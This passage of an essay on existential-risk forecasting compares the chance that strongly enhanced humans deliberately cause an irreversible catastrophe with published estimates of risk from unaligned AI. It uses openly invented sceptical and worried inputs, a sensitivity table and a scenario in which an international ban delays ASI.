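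| Toby Ord, 2020 | Unaligned AI causes existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% |
| James Fodor, 2020 | Unaligned AI causes existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.05% |
| Buck Shlegeris, 2020 | AI causes existential catastrophe | 50% |

The highest of the 2020 figures is a thousand times the lowest, partly because Fodor considered only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe. The estimates are also not independent, as Aird still warned in the May 2023 version of the database that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. AI researchers remain divided. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 of them in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

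Ord's figure is the most useful for comparison because he explained how he reached it. He thought there was a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within the century and, if they did, a 20% chance that they would lose control of the future. The 50% now looks too low given recent forecasts. If the chance of ASI this century is 95% and the 20% stays the same, the risk from AI is 19%.

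### The request for an estimate

In 2025, Ebenezer Dukakis asked for separate estimates of the risk from very intelligent people and very intelligent machines, assuming in each case that someone had developed the technology. Dukakis thought a good forecaster could produce rough figures in a few hours and then invite others to find mistakes in them. tsvibt replied that few resources were available for such analysis and that every critic had a different objection. Nobody seems to have published the estimates since.

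One reason for the lack of estimates may be that there is no good method for making them. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* finds no single best way to quantify existential risks and reports that researchers often repeat poor estimates when better ones exist. It recommends wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. No one seems to have done a Delphi study on enhancement.

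### A worked calculation

Without an expert estimate, it is still possible to see what someone would have to believe for the risk to be large. The risk of enhanced people deliberately causing an existential catastrophe is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. Strongly enhanced adults exist by a given date.
2. At least one of them, or a group of them, tries to dominate or destroy humanity.
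3. At least one attempt succeeds.
4. The result is irreversible.

The last step excludes disasters from which humanity could recover. A plague that killed half of humanity would probably not count as irreversible, and neither would a world dictatorship that fell after 50 years.

All the inputs in the table are invented. They assume that ASI has not arrived first.

| | Sceptical, 2050 | Worried, 2050 | Sceptical, 2100 | Worried, 2100 |
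|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly enhanced adults exist | 1% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Someone tries | 1% | 63% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| An attempt succeeds | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| The result is irreversible | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| **Total risk** | **1 in 1 billion** | **1 in 3,200** | **1 in 79,000** | **1 in 25** |

The first row is low for 2050 because even a child conceived in 2030 would be only 20 by then. The second row is based on an assumed 1,000 enhanced adults in 2050 and 100,000 in 2100. The sceptic thinks 1 in 100,000 of them would attempt something so extreme, and the worried person thinks 1 in 1,000 would. With 100,000 enhanced adults, someone would probably try even at the sceptic's rate.

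A group that tries to cause a catastrophe may fall far short of it. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to wipe out everyone except its own few thousand members. It tried to make an anthrax weapon and attacked people with nerve gas, but killed fewer than 30. More able members might have done far more damage, but nobody knows how much.

In Dukakis's question, the technology exists, so the first row has to be left out. The risk by 2100 is then about 0.006% with the sceptical inputs and 5% with the worried ones. Ord's corresponding figure for AI is 20%, which is four times the worried figure and about 3,200 times the sceptical one. But people can be sceptical about one technology and worried about the other. Someone who accepted Fodor's 0.05% for AI and the worried inputs for enhancement would consider enhancement by far the greater danger.

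### The input that matters most

Changing one sceptical input for 2100 at a time to its worried value shows which disagreement has the greatest effect:

| Input changed | Total risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0013% |
| Someone tries | 0.002% |
| Strongly enhanced adults exist | 0.005% |
| The result is irreversible | 0.006% |
| An attempt succeeds | 0.13% |

The chance of success matters most, partly because the two sets of inputs differ most on it, and partly because raising the other three inputs to 100% would still leave the sceptic's total risk at only 0.1%. Evidence that enhanced people were kinder or crueller than others would therefore change the sceptic's answer much less than evidence about what a very intelligent person or group could achieve against resistance. For 2050, the chance that someone tries matters almost as much, because there would be few enhanced adults and possibly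 no malicious ones.

Someone who can't decide between the two sets of inputs should weight each set's risk by its chance of being right, rather than choose a number halfway down the list. If the worried inputs have a 10% chance of being right and the sceptical ones 90%, the average risk by 2100 is about 0.4%, nearly all of it from the worried inputs. That is four times Ord's figure for nuclear war, so a person can think enhancement is very probably safe and still have reason to take the risk seriously.

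The calculation leaves out accidents, discoveries that other people misuse, and the effect of enhanced researchers on AI. The effect on AI could easily be larger than the direct risk. If strongly enhanced people would raise or lower the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, and the sceptic gives a 20% chance that such people exist by 2100, the expected change is 0.2 percentage points. That is about 160 times the sceptic's figure for deliberate catastrophe. For a sceptic, the case for or against enhancement therefore depends almost entirely on whether it would make AI safer.

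### If an agreement delays ASI

Without an agreement to delay ASI, enhanced people would probably have little time to cause a catastrophe before ASI arrives. Suppose that governments agree in 2030 to ban ASI, and that the ban has a fixed chance of failing each year until 2100. For simplicity, suppose that ASI arrives as soon as the ban fails, that it has Ord's 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that enhanced people pose no separate danger if ASI arrives before 2100.

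| | Chance of ASI by 2100 | Risk from AI | Risk from enhancement, worried | Risk from enhancement, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 95% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.00006% |
| Ban with a 1% yearly chance of failing | 51% | 10% | 2% | 0.0006% |
| Ban with a 0.1% yearly chance of failing | 7% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.0012% |

With the worried inputs, enhancement is the greater risk only if the ban's yearly chance of failing is below about 0.26%. Few international agreements have lasted 70 years, let alone been that reliable. With the sceptical inputs, the risk from AI is more than a thousand times the risk from enhancement in every row.

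A ban could also change the inputs. It would give researchers more time to solve alignment. If that cut the chance of catastrophe from ASI to 5%, the risk from AI under the weaker ban would fall to about 2.5%, close to the pessimistic figure for enhancement. Governments might also spend more on enhancement because they could no longer rely on ASI for scientific progress, which would make strongly enhanced adults more likely by 2100. But the ban might slow the biological research too if scientists lost access to the best AI systems.

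The ranking can change sooner for people who care most about outcomes worse than extinction. Suppose 10% of irreversible catastrophes caused by enhanced people would be that bad, compared with 1% of those caused by AI, because a cruel ruler might keep victims alive. With the worried inputs and no agreement, AI is the more likely cause of such an outcome, at 0.19% against 0.02% for enhancement. Under the weaker ban, enhancement is the more likely cause, at 0.2% against 0.1% for AI. None of these figures includes an unenhanced dictator with an obedient ASI, a danger that Bostrom listed separately in 2002.
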